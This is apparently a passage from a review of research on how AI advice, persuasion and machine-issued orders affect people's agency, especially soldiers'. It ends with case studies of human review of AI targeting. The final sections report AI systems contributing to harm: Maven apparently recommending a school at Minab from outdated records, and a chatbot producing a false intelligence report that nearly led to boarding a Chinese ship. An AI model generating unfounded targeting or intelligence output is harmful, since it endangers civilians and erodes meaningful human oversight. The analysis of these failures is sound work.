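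A loud voice can also interfere with thinking. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, put 26 professional pilots through eight flights in a moving simulator. Some flights included a frightening event, such as a lightning strike, a false stall alarm, or heavy cargo breaking loose with a crash. During the flights, a voice read out a number every two and a half seconds, and the pilots clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Pilots who reported being more startled took longer to answer. Surprise, meaning that an event was unexpected, had no significant association with their speed. But the pilots rated their own startle after each flight, so some may have remembered being more startled because they had struggled with the numbers.

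*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* cites older experiments in which a startling noise disrupted simple reactions for one to three seconds and more complex information processing for 30 to 60 seconds. A lieutenant might have to make his decision in that time. If a sudden shout made him stop before he could think, it would reduce his agency even if he felt no pressure to obey. He might recover it afterwards, since he could look again and resume firing. But if the shout startled him into firing, he could not undo any harm to the people in the house.

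### A human face

A small study has tested Probasco and Jang's question about humanlike machines. For *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, Gall and Stanton (2024) recruited 31 adults in Australia through Facebook. Participants guided aircraft past a zone of enemy fire to a landing strip, while an AI teammate recommended routes that they could accept, reject or ignore. Each participant played 24 short rounds with six different teammates. Three of the teammates had a man's face, three had a mechanical face, and all wore army green.

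Participants accepted recommendations in about 21 percent of the 8,195 decisions that Gall and Stanton counted. The odds of accepting were 32 percent lower with a machine-like teammate than with a humanlike one. That would be the difference between accepting, say, 17 percent and 23 percent of recommendations.

The face may not have caused the difference, because only the humanlike teammates spoke. Before each round they said, in a synthetic voice with an Australian accent, "I am here to help the mission succeed." The experiment would also have needed a silent humanlike teammate and a talking machine-like one to separate the effect of voice from that of appearance. Holbrook and colleagues separated the two and found that a humanlike body added nothing.

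Gall and Stanton also seem to have treated the 8,195 decisions in their regression as independent, although the same 31 people made them. If one participant liked the humanlike teammates, that preference would count hundreds of times. So the true uncertainty is probably larger than their results suggest.

Other experiments that Gall and Stanton review have had mixed results. One used the same air-traffic simulation and found no significant effect of human likeness on trust. In another, by de Visser and colleagues, people initially trusted a humanlike adviser less than a plain computer, but their trust in it fell less than their trust in the computer when the advice was bad. That finding may matter more for agency than a higher rate of acceptance. If a drone's pleasant face leads a soldier to keep trusting it after it has made mistakes, he is failing to revise his beliefs when he has reason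 to.

### Rank and labels

Gall and Stanton also gave the teammates ranks. Every participant was a two-star officer, and each teammate wore one, two or three stars. The odds of accepting a recommendation were about one and a half times as high for the lowest rank as for the highest. Gall and Stanton had expected the opposite for humanlike teammates, because soldiers tend to trust their superiors.

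Gall and Stanton suggest this is because their participants didn't much believe in hierarchy, scoring 2.91 out of 7 on a questionnaire with items such as "Employees should not express disagreement to their managers." Soldiers might well score higher. But it isn't clear that participants thought about rank at all. After each round, they rated how far their teammate had been a leader or a follower, and the average ratings for all six teammates fell between 3.75 and 3.95 out of 7. Gall and Stanton advise caution about the findings on rank. They think participants may have been rating performance rather than status.

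Another doubt is that the study counted taking manual control of an aircraft as a sign of distrust, along with rejecting or ignoring a recommendation. Every participant played the same number of rounds with each rank of teammate, but the study counted 3,231 decisions with high-ranking teammates and only 2,235 with low-ranking ones. If people had accepted the same number of recommendations from each rank, those totals would make the odds of acceptance about 1.6 times as high for the lowest rank. So participants may have followed both ranks equally often but steered more aircraft themselves when a three-star teammate was advising them.

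Nobody in the experiment could punish a two-star officer for ignoring a three-star teammate, so the stars were only a label. Some participants took them as a sign of ability. One trusted a teammate because it "felt like 3 stars and human attributes to have better judgement." Another began by trusting the ranks but "evolved to trust based on the situation." People should treat a label as the second participant did, as a first guess to revise as evidence comes in.

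An adviser's label alone can affect how people respond to advice. Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust*, had 171 volunteers guess whether a hidden card was higher or lower than the one before it. One group received suggestions supposedly from earlier players, and another received suggestions supposedly from an AI algorithm. The suggestions were right only by chance, but people followed the AI's more often and said they believed them more. The AI had no humanlike features, so a face or voice can't explain the difference. However, the game had no stakes, and the players had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice. Sharan and Romano cite earlier research in which people without expertise preferred algorithmic advice, but this preference faded among experts choosing between an algorithm and their own judgment.

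Nobody seems to have tested Probasco and Jang's example, in which the same system is called either an "expert advisor" or a "support tool." The closest evidence comes from the West Point cadets, who changed their answers more readily when the adviser was described as extensively tested, though its advice was no better. The description presumably worked by making them think the adviser was more reliable.

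Labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't seem to weaken it either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that research has not found such labels to make AI-generated messages less persuasive. In the case of the drone that pleads in a child's voice, telling the soldiers that the voice was synthetic would remove the deception, but they might be just as likely to give in.

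### Argument, emotion and personal appeals

Most experiments on AI persuasion are about politics, and nearly all use text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults either read a message written by an AI or discussed a political issue with one for about nine minutes. The conversation shifted their opinions by roughly 10 percentage points and the message by roughly 7. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

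A conversation may work better than a message for reasons that support agency. People can ask about whatever they doubt, as Hobbes thought anyone receiving counsel should be able to do. The most persuasive chatbots in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* supplied a lot of information, and tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. But the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Someone who changes his mind because of false claims is still deciding for reasons, though many of them are bad.

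AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary on studies of this kind, reports that chatbots persuaded voters more effectively by calmly discussing evidence than by telling stories, using social influence or trying to stir up anger. But anger about a policy is quite different from pity for children who may die in the next few seconds, and voters had time to consider whether a chatbot was trying to sway them through emotion.

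It is less clear whether the same techniques change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI changed both people's attitudes and their behavior, but the two effects were unrelated. Prompting the AI to give information was among the best ways of changing attitudes but the worst way of getting people to sign a petition. The more people said they had learned, the more their attitudes moved (a correlation of 0.85), while the correlation between learning and behavior was −0.16. However, the reported significance levels imply that each correlation rests on only about eight data points, so learning and behavior could still be substantially related.

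This matters for the drone because its message is meant to prompt an action. If soldiers are like people asked to sign a petition, the message that best convinces a lieutenant that there are civilians in the house might not be the one that best stops him from shooting. But people can agree with a petition and not bother to sign it, whereas a lieutenant who comes to believe that he is firing on children has a much stronger and more immediate reason to act. The message would not give him that new reason if he already knew, as many of the men at My Lai did.

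Presentation can strongly affect what shoppers choose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured how often people chose a sponsored book under five forms of promotion. The share ranged from 22 to 61 percent, compared with 20 percent expected from random choice. The stakes of choosing a book are low, so people had less reason to resist persuasion than a lieutenant under fire would have.

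A machine can also apply social pressure through another machine. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an AI tried to change people's attitudes to their eating habits, and in some conditions a second AI listened too. When the conversation began with an icebreaker, people's attitudes moved 0.625 points further on average if the second AI appeared persuaded than if it didn't. But compared with having no second AI, a persuaded one made no significant difference, and an unpersuaded one reduced the effect by 0.358 points.

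So the doubter seems to have mattered more than the convert. An army that wanted to preserve its officers' judgment could give them a second system that looks for reasons to reject the drone's advice. Agreement between two drones deserves less weight than it might appear to, since drones running the same software tend to make the same mistakes.

Evidence on the tone of a persuasive voice comes mainly from commerce. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia tested voice chatbots in a field experiment and found that gentle and stern tones worked better than a flirtatious one, and that statements worked better than questions. No voice was best for everyone, and the results varied with the customer's sex, the product's price, the city, and whether it was a weekday. Marketing studies comparing voice with text have also had mixed results. A tone that worked on shoppers might therefore fail with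 soldiers, or work on them in training but not in battle.

*AI out-persuades expert humans* found that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in text, but the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. It also warns that spoken and face-to-face conversation differ from text in many ways, and that the AI's advantage over strangers might not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. This last caveat would apply to a lieutenant who hears the drone say one thing and his sergeant another.

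### The missing comparison

None of the persuasion experiments involved soldiers in combat, and the cockpit experiments measured how fast people reacted to messages they did not want to refuse. Nobody appears to have tested how soldiers under time pressure respond to the same content delivered as text, calm speech, urgent speech and an emotional appeal.

Such an experiment could take place in a simulator, where a squad is firing on a house and a drone reports that only unarmed civilians are inside. Each soldier would first press a button to acknowledge the message, which would remove most differences in whether soldiers noticed it. The soldiers would then say what the message meant and how likely it was to be true, and decide whether to hold fire. In some trials the drone would be wrong, and a careful soldier could see gunmen at the windows.

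Recruiting enough soldiers would be difficult. If each soldier made a single decision, an experiment would need about 385 soldiers per message to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 50 to 60 percent. The four messages would require about 1,540 soldiers, compared with 236 cadets in the West Point study. Testing each soldier several times would reduce the number needed, but soldiers who had received several false reports might stop believing the drone.

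The experiment could also measure discomfort as an equivalent penalty. In the earlier model of an officer's decision, a penalty of 20 for every refusal lowered the confidence he needed to hold fire from 50 to 40 percent. If soldiers who read the text held fire at 50 percent confidence and those who heard the urgent voice did so at 40 percent, the voice would have had the same effect as a penalty of 20, even though no one threatened a penalty. Startle might produce the same shift, so the experiment would also need a group that read the text just after an equally loud, meaningless noise.

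## What happens when the machine gives orders?

Psychologists have tested whether people obey orders from a robot as readily as orders from a person. They have also tested whether people feel less agency when they follow orders, though people gave the orders in those experiments.

### Milgram's experiments

This research goes back to experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s, as Uzelac and Yang explain in *Obedience to Authority*. A volunteer played the "teacher" in what he believed was a study of memory. An actor played the "learner," strapped to a chair in the next room. After each wrong answer, an experimenter in a gray lab coat had the teacher press the next of 30 switches, labeled from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. At 150 volts the learner banged on the wall and demanded his release, at 300 he refused to answer, and after 315 he was silent.

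If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter worked through four prods, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." In the best-known version, 65 percent of the teachers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

Other versions of the experiment gave very different results. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6 percent went to the end. The rate varied between versions with how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, how far he was from the teacher, and how close the teacher was to the learner.

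Some teachers also doubted that the learner was suffering. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) reports that teachers who believed he was in pain were about two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter as those who doubted it. Teachers who had gone to 450 volts had a motive to say they never believed he was in pain, so belief may not explain the whole difference. But the 65 percent figure probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger because a scientist told them to.

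### Robots in the experimenter's place

Researchers can't ethically repeat Milgram's full procedure today. Jerry Burger stopped his 2009 replication at 150 volts because 79 percent of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the maximum. Jarrett (2011), in *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies*, reports that 70 percent of Burger's participants were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 percent of Milgram's.

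In *Obedience to robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used a similar shortened procedure in Poland. A humanoid robot instructed 20 participants and a professor instructed another 20. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 90 percent of each group pressed all ten switches. The two people who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth switch, while the two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and the ninth.

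With groups this small, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. A difference would also be hard to detect because almost everyone obeys in this procedure. In a repeat of the usual version, reported in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 participants pressed every switch. If ten switches aren't enough to make most people refuse, a robot might have much less authority than a professor and still get 90 percent of participants to obey.

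IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* describes an earlier experiment at the University of Manitoba, in which participants renamed computer files by hand, a boring task that gave them more reason to quit. The experimenter, "Jim," was either a 27-year-old man in a lab coat or a robot, which Discover reports was 58 centimeters tall. A hidden operator controlled the robot. Sessions ended after 80 minutes, or once a participant had objected five times.

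When a man gave the orders, 86 percent of participants kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 percent when a robot gave them. All participants had been told twice that they could quit at any time. Some argued with the robot and then went back to renaming files. The researchers also noted that people might take a strange instruction as a sign that the robot was malfunctioning, or see a nearby human as the one really in charge.

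That last reaction suggests that some people who obey a robot are obeying whoever put it there. A follow-up by the Manitoba group is consistent with this. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) again found that about half of participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. They found no effect of the robot's body, or of whether people thought it was acting autonomously, and suggest that its perceived authority may matter more. For a drone, this would mean that soldiers' beliefs about who deployed it could matter more than how it looks.

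A more recent experiment found a smaller gap between robot and human. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, had participants change file extensions while supervised by a person or a humanoid robot called Pepper. Obedience was 63 percent under the robot and 75 percent under the person.

The people who worked for the robot also did less. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* reports that they finished an average of 224 files and took an average of 82 seconds per file, while those who worked for the human finished 355 and took 23 seconds. These figures are hard to reconcile, because people who took more than three times as long per file should have finished far fewer than 224. A few very slow participants may have raised the average time. Still, many participants seem to have complied with the robot without trying very hard.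 Soldiers could do the same. For example, a sergeant whose squad was ordered by a drone to check a house for civilians could just glance through the door.

All these experiments tested orders to keep doing something unpleasant, whereas a Thompson drone would order soldiers to stop doing something they might badly want to do. The participants also faced no penalty for refusing. About half of the people in the Manitoba experiments did refuse, so the others presumably could have. Those who objected and then carried on did something they didn't want to do because a robot told them to, but that doesn't mean they were unable to leave.

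### Do forceful orders backfire?

Burger copied Milgram's four prods word for word. Haslam, Reicher and Birney, in *Nothing by mere authority*, give the share of people who continued after each one:

| Prod | Continued |
|---|---|
| "Please continue" | 64% |
| "The experiment requires that you continue" | 46% |
| "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | 10% |
| "You have no other choice, you must go on" | 0% |

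Burger and two colleagues concluded that the more a prod resembled an order, the less likely people were to comply. Recordings of Milgram's sessions seem to support this. According to The Open University's *'Please continue'*, which draws on 140 of them, the polite first prod almost always worked, while participants tended to walk out when the experimenter argued with them. One participant answered the fourth prod with "If this were Russia maybe, but not in America."

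But the experimenter always used the prods in the same order, so only people who had already resisted three of them heard the fourth. Suppose half of the people who hesitate will stop no matter what the experimenter says, and the other half will continue after any prod. The first prod would then work on 50 percent of them and the other three on nobody, even though the wording made no difference.

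Haslam, Reicher and Birney ran an online experiment with 100 British adults to separate the effect of the prods' wording from that of their order. Participants saw pictures of 30 groups of people and had to choose a negative word for each. This was easy at first, because the series began with the Ku Klux Klan, but it ended with a family walking in a park. Each participant saw the same one of the four prods after every picture, above buttons for continuing and stopping.

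People who read that the experiment required them to continue went further than those who read "Please continue" or those who read that they had no choice. The polite request and the order did not differ significantly in their effects. The experiment is therefore better evidence that giving a reason increases compliance than that giving an order reduces it.

Haslam, Reicher and Birney also report that the prods that sounded most like orders tended to be less effective, but this correlation is based on only four prods. The most order-like prod, "You have no other choice", was also plainly false because it appeared right above a button for stopping, so participants may have objected more to the falsehood than to the command.

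They explain Milgram's results by "engaged followership," which means that people kept going because they identified with the scientists and wanted the research to succeed. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a new analysis that raises a problem for this view. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked tapes of 136 sessions against the rules of the supposed memory test. None of the teachers who went to 450 volts followed the rules throughout. They often read out the next question while the learner was screaming, so he couldn't have heard it. People who cared about the science should have wanted him to hear the question.

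The obedient teachers broke the rules in 48.4 percent of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6 percent for those who eventually quit. Timing may explain some of this gap, because violations became much more common as the learner's protests grew, and the quitters left before the end, so more of their sequences came from the quiet early part. The tapes also can't show whether teachers broke the rules because they were under stress or because they had stopped caring about the test. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the experimenter's silence while teachers broke the rules may have been a form of coercive control, although he didn't threaten anyone.

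These experiments give an army little reason to build a drone that insists on obedience. "Hold fire, the people in the house are unarmed" at least gives a lieutenant a reason to comply, while "You have no choice" may remind him that he can refuse. But laboratory volunteers have little obligation to obey an experimenter, whereas soldiers have accepted that their superiors may give them orders. A curt order from Captain Medina did stop a platoon at My Lai. The same words might work from a drone if soldiers believed that an officer had issued them, and fail if they thought the software had generated them on its own.

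### How psychologists measure the feeling of authorship

Burger's team also studied what participants said during and after the experiment. Jarrett reports that people who said they were responsible for their actions were the least likely to go past 150 volts. Those who expressed concern for the learner needed more prodding but were just as likely to go on as everyone else. Feeling responsible may help people to refuse, or people who had decided to refuse may have been more willing to claim responsibility.

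If the feeling does help, it matters whether orders weaken it. Psychologists use "sense of agency" for the experience of causing one's own actions and their effects. People's direct reports of it are unreliable because they like to take credit for good results and avoid blame for bad ones, so many researchers use an indirect measure called intentional binding.

In a typical test, a person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they moved voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain made their finger move. *Beyond the "urge to move"* describes another version, in which people watch a clock and report when they pressed the key and when they heard the tone. They place the key press too late and the tone too early, so the two seem closer together than they were. Researchers treat a shorter estimate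 as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders*, used this measure to compare people who gave orders with people who received them. They tested 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent had two keys. One gave the victim a real, painful electric shock and earned the agent five cents, and the other did nothing to the victim. Either key also produced a tone after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds.

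Agents who chose for themselves estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds on average. When a commander told them which key to press, their average estimate rose to 487. Their rating of their own responsibility fell from 89 percent when they chose freely to 41 percent under orders.

The missing sense of agency did not pass to the commander. Commanders estimated the delay at 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched the agent choose. Yet they rated their own responsibility at 81.5 percent, almost as high as the free agents did. They seem to have known that they caused the shocks without feeling the agency that binding is supposed to measure. Participants also delivered slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents (31.6 out of 60 on average, compared with 29.2).

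### Cadets and privates under orders

Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, ran two similar experiments with members of the Belgian armed forces. This time the experimenter gave the orders. The researchers call this condition "coercion," but acknowledge that coercion in the strict sense requires force or a threat. They could not ethically use either, so they tested the effect of a command instead.

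The first experiment compared 39 civilian students with 38 junior cadets, all men. Because people use a scale of milliseconds differently, Caspar and colleagues measured each man's estimates in standard deviations from his own average. Civilians' estimates were 0.17 below average when they chose freely and 0.11 above it when they followed orders, so orders weakened their binding. The cadets showed no significant difference between the two conditions. Their estimates were only 0.03 below average when they chose freely, and Caspar and colleagues conclude that the cadets' sense of agency was already reduced before anyone gave them an order.

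The scoring method makes this conclusion less secure than it sounds. A man whose estimates were consistently short or consistently long would score about zero in both conditions. The scores do show that being free to choose made less difference to the cadets than to the civilians, but they can't easily show whether the cadets felt in control of their actions all the time or hardly ever.

It is also unclear whether the army caused the difference. The cadets had just begun training and were about three years younger than the students. Caspar and colleagues tested whether personality traits explained the result and found no convincing evidence that they did, but the men who chose a military academy may still have differed from the students in some way that the questionnaires missed.

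An army captain in uniform gave the orders to half of the men in each group, and a scientist in civilian clothes gave them to the other half. This made no detectable difference to binding. The effect of an order may thus depend more on having no choice than on the rank of whoever gives it. If so, an order relayed by a drone might feel much like an order from a captain. But each combination had only about 20 men, too few to rule out a moderate difference, and both experimenters drew authority from the same study.

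The second experiment compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. The senior cadets had trained as officers for about five years. Their results resembled the civilians', with estimates 0.13 below average when they chose freely and 0.09 above it under orders. Neither the junior cadets nor the privates showed a significant change. The privates had been in the army for about as long as the senior cadets, so length of service doesn't explain the difference between those two groups. Caspar and colleagues suggest that the senior cadets had regained a sense of agency because officer training teaches people to answer for what they and their troops do.

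An alternative explanation is that cadets with a weak sense of agency drop out before they become seniors. Caspar and colleagues checked which junior cadets later left, and found that those who stayed had shown a weaker sense of agency than those who left. This makes the training explanation more plausible, but the experiment compared different men at one point in time rather than following the same cadets for five years. Senior cadets also had master's degrees, while privates needed only an elementary school certificate.

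The results from electrodes on the men's scalps were somewhat different. In the first experiment, the brain's early response to the tone was weaker under orders in both civilians and junior cadets, which Caspar and colleagues interpret as weaker processing of what the action had caused. In the second, the response was strong in senior cadets and weak in privates, whether or not they were following orders. So orders affected the senior cadets' time estimates but not their brains' response to the tone.

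In *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, a review of Caspar's book on this research, McCauley (2025) doubts that the shock experiments capture obedience as it occurs in atrocities. Participants may have obeyed largely to help the experimenter get results. They also both gave and received shocks, which could make giving them seem fair, whereas the villagers at My Lai had no chance to do the same to the soldiers. McCauley adds that the research never measured how responsible participants thought the experimenter was, so it can't show whether they passed their own responsibility to the person giving orders, as Milgram believed.

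### Drone operators with an AI beside them

None of these experiments on the sense of agency used a machine. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prevel and colleagues (2024) developed a battlefield simulation for that purpose, in which people decide whether to attack when moral values conflict. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino and colleagues (2025) then had military cadets play drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. The cadets worked without an AI in one block of trials, with an aggressive AI in another, and with a conservative AI in a third.

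The AI's input influenced cadets' decisions in the morally difficult trials. Their implicit sense of agency was higher in those trials than in the easy ones. But they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

Implicit agency rose with the moral difficulty of the choice, while reported responsibility fell when an AI was present. Because these results come from different comparisons, they don't show that an AI makes people feel more like authors and less responsible at the same time. Implicit agency may have risen because a hard choice holds people's attention more than an easy one. The AI also gave advice, not orders, so the experiment doesn't show how cadets would have felt if they had been ordered to act.

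A simpler experiment did find both effects from the same cause. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, had people stop a growing circle before it turned red, either alone or with "Bobby," a computer program that sometimes stopped the circle itself. When participants stopped it themselves, they rated their control at 69 out of 100 if they were working alone and 63 if Bobby could also have acted. But binding was stronger with Bobby. When asked to reproduce the delay between the tone and the color change, participants held a key down for 98 percent of the true time when alone and 91 percent with Bobby. A second experiment found the same pattern, and no significant difference in either measure when Bobby merely watched.

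Not every study finds that AI affects soldiers' choices. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* describes experiments in which AI input made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because they trusted what they could see for themselves. This fits the earlier evidence that people rely on a machine more when they are unsure.

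### What does intentional binding measure?

The name "intentional binding" implies that intention causes the effect, which many researchers now doubt. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* cites studies that found binding in people who only watched an action. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that binding can be as strong without an intended action as with one, and that intention adds little or nothing.

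The main alternative explanation is that people expect a cause and its effect to occur close together, so if they believe that a key press caused a tone, they may judge the gap to be shorter than it was. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* expresses this mathematically. In its model, a person's estimate shifts toward the delay they expected whenever they judge that one event caused the other, whether or not the movement was voluntary. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* adds attention and predictability as possible influences.

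Caspar and three colleagues reply in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (2021) that participants pressed a key and produced a tone in both conditions. The physical causation was the same, so a difference in binding should come from whether the person chose the action. This is a good answer to the view that causation alone determines how long the gap between key press and tone seems, but people's beliefs about causation could still differ between conditions. An agent who has just heard "give a shock" might regard the order as the real cause of the shock and her own key press as a minor step. Her attention might also differ, since she had no decision to make.

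The same 2021 experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect. Among 25 people in a brain scanner, orders did not weaken binding on average, but people's ratings of their own responsibility fell by 63 percent. If both measures captured a single sense of agency, it would be strange for only one of them to fall.

### Feeling less like an author

Even if binding perfectly measured how strongly people feel that their actions are their own, it wouldn't show how much control they have. In the scanner experiment, both buttons worked on every trial, whatever participants were told to do. Participants disobeyed 1.4 of their 48 orders on average, and the researchers excluded one person who had pressed the opposite button throughout a block. Participants' sense of responsibility fell, but nothing except the instruction stopped them from sparing the victim on every trial.

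The commanders in the 2018 experiment are an even clearer case. They had nearly complete control over whether the victim got a shock when they gave the orders, since the agents generally obeyed, and none when they only watched. Their binding was the same in both roles.

People can also feel that a decision is theirs when they have little control over it. A lieutenant may agonize over whether to fire on a house and feel the decision is entirely his, even though the drone selected the only image he saw and cropped out the children. Salatino's cadets showed a stronger implicit sense of agency in the morally difficult trials, the same trials in which the AI swayed their decisions.

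Ratings of responsibility need separate treatment, because a person who gives a low rating may be making a judgment about blame. An agent who rates her responsibility at 41 percent may know that she could have pressed the other key, but think that the commander deserves most of the blame. Her rating would then be an opinion about blame, which could be right or wrong, and not a report that she was unable to refuse. Whether that opinion should reduce her guilt in court is a legal question.

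The feeling may still affect how people use the control they have. A soldier who thinks he is merely carrying out the drone's orders might not bother to look at the house, and so never find a reason to refuse. Burger's study provides some evidence for this, since participants who said they felt responsible were more likely to stop. Caspar and colleagues couldn't test this with their soldiers because hardly any disobeyed.

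If officer training does strengthen the sense of agency, it could be worth having, but it would help a lieutenant only when he can act on what he notices. If he has eight seconds and a single drone image, training could make him feel more responsible for the decision without giving him a better way to make it.

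## When does the right to override stop being real?

Regulations may give an officer the right to reject anything a machine recommends. Even without any threat from the machine, that right is worth little if he has no time to look at the recommendation or nothing to check it against, or if he has good reason to think his superiors want him to approve it. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

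### A thousand targets in a day

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that Maven runs Claude, Anthropic's language model, and helped generate and prioritize targets in the Iran war. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of that war.

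If one person had reviewed 1,000 targets in those 24 hours without a break, each target would have received 86 seconds. Twenty people working in parallel could have spent about 29 minutes on each target, or about 14 minutes if they had worked twelve-hour shifts with ten on duty at a time. Twenty is only an illustration, and the number of reviewers in the Iran war doesn't seem to be public, but it is a plausible team size. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people using Maven in an Army corps had earlier matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 people.

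Someone with half an hour can look at a photograph of a building but may not be able to find out what the building is now used for. A source told The Intercept (2026) that a proper check involves corroborating the target with other intelligence, then assessing the site and the risk to civilians "as near real time as possible."

These averages assume that all the reviewing happened on the day of the strikes. But armies can list fixed sites, such as bases and radar stations, long before a war. If people had already approved 800 of the 1,000 targets, twenty reviewers would have had 144 minutes for each of the other 200. So the number of strikes alone doesn't prove that anyone was rushed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators get very little time to review targets, but O'Connor's article gives no figures.

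Early review has its own weakness, because it establishes only what was on a site when somebody looked. A base can't move, but part of it can be put to a different use after the review. Reviewers on the day of a strike may then treat the target as settled because a colleague once approved it.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are as high as 175.

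The school building had once belonged to the Iranian military base next door. A preliminary American inquiry found that officers at US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Public information showed a school there, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who had only the old data and didn't compare old and new photographs would have had little reason to doubt the target.

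Maven's role in this is less certain. People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site based on records that still labeled it a Revolutionary Guard facility. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Semafor's sources blamed humans rather than AI. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision, but EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

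Bloomberg's sources and Semafor's may both be right. People had failed to update the record, and the software could have turned it into a recommendation while working as designed. The reviewers could reject that recommendation, but if they had only the record behind it, they could not have discovered that the record was out of date. More time would have helped only if they had used it to get a new photograph or search for the school's name.

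The strike is therefore better evidence of the need for independent information than of the danger of haste. Newser's *Iranian School Appeared on US List of Targets* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, reports that the school was on an American target list. If someone added it well before the war, the military had time to check it again. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes a note that identified the site as a school but that the military missed. If so, the Americans had the information that would have saved the school, but the people approving the strike didn't see it.

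Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) reports that Palantir has changed the software to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. The Decoder also mentions a proposal to automatically check targets against public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine.

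How much these changes help depends on which data the software uses. Suppose a human reviewer and an automated check each miss one wrong target in ten. If they fail for unrelated reasons, only one wrong target in a hundred gets past both, but if they rely on the same outdated record, they will tend to fail together, and nearly one in ten may still get through. A comparison with a current map might have revealed the school at Minab, while rereading an old database entry would not have. A flag from the software would also give the reviewer a specific reason to refuse. But reviewers who know that the software has already checked a target may look at it less carefully themselves.

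### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes the account given by CNN's sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials examined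 the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

Anyone who received the report was free to doubt it, but it looked like an ordinary intelligence product. More people acted on it as it spread, but that added no evidence. If the planners, the aircrews and the boarding party all believed the ship was carrying nuclear components, it was because of one chatbot's answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question their data. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

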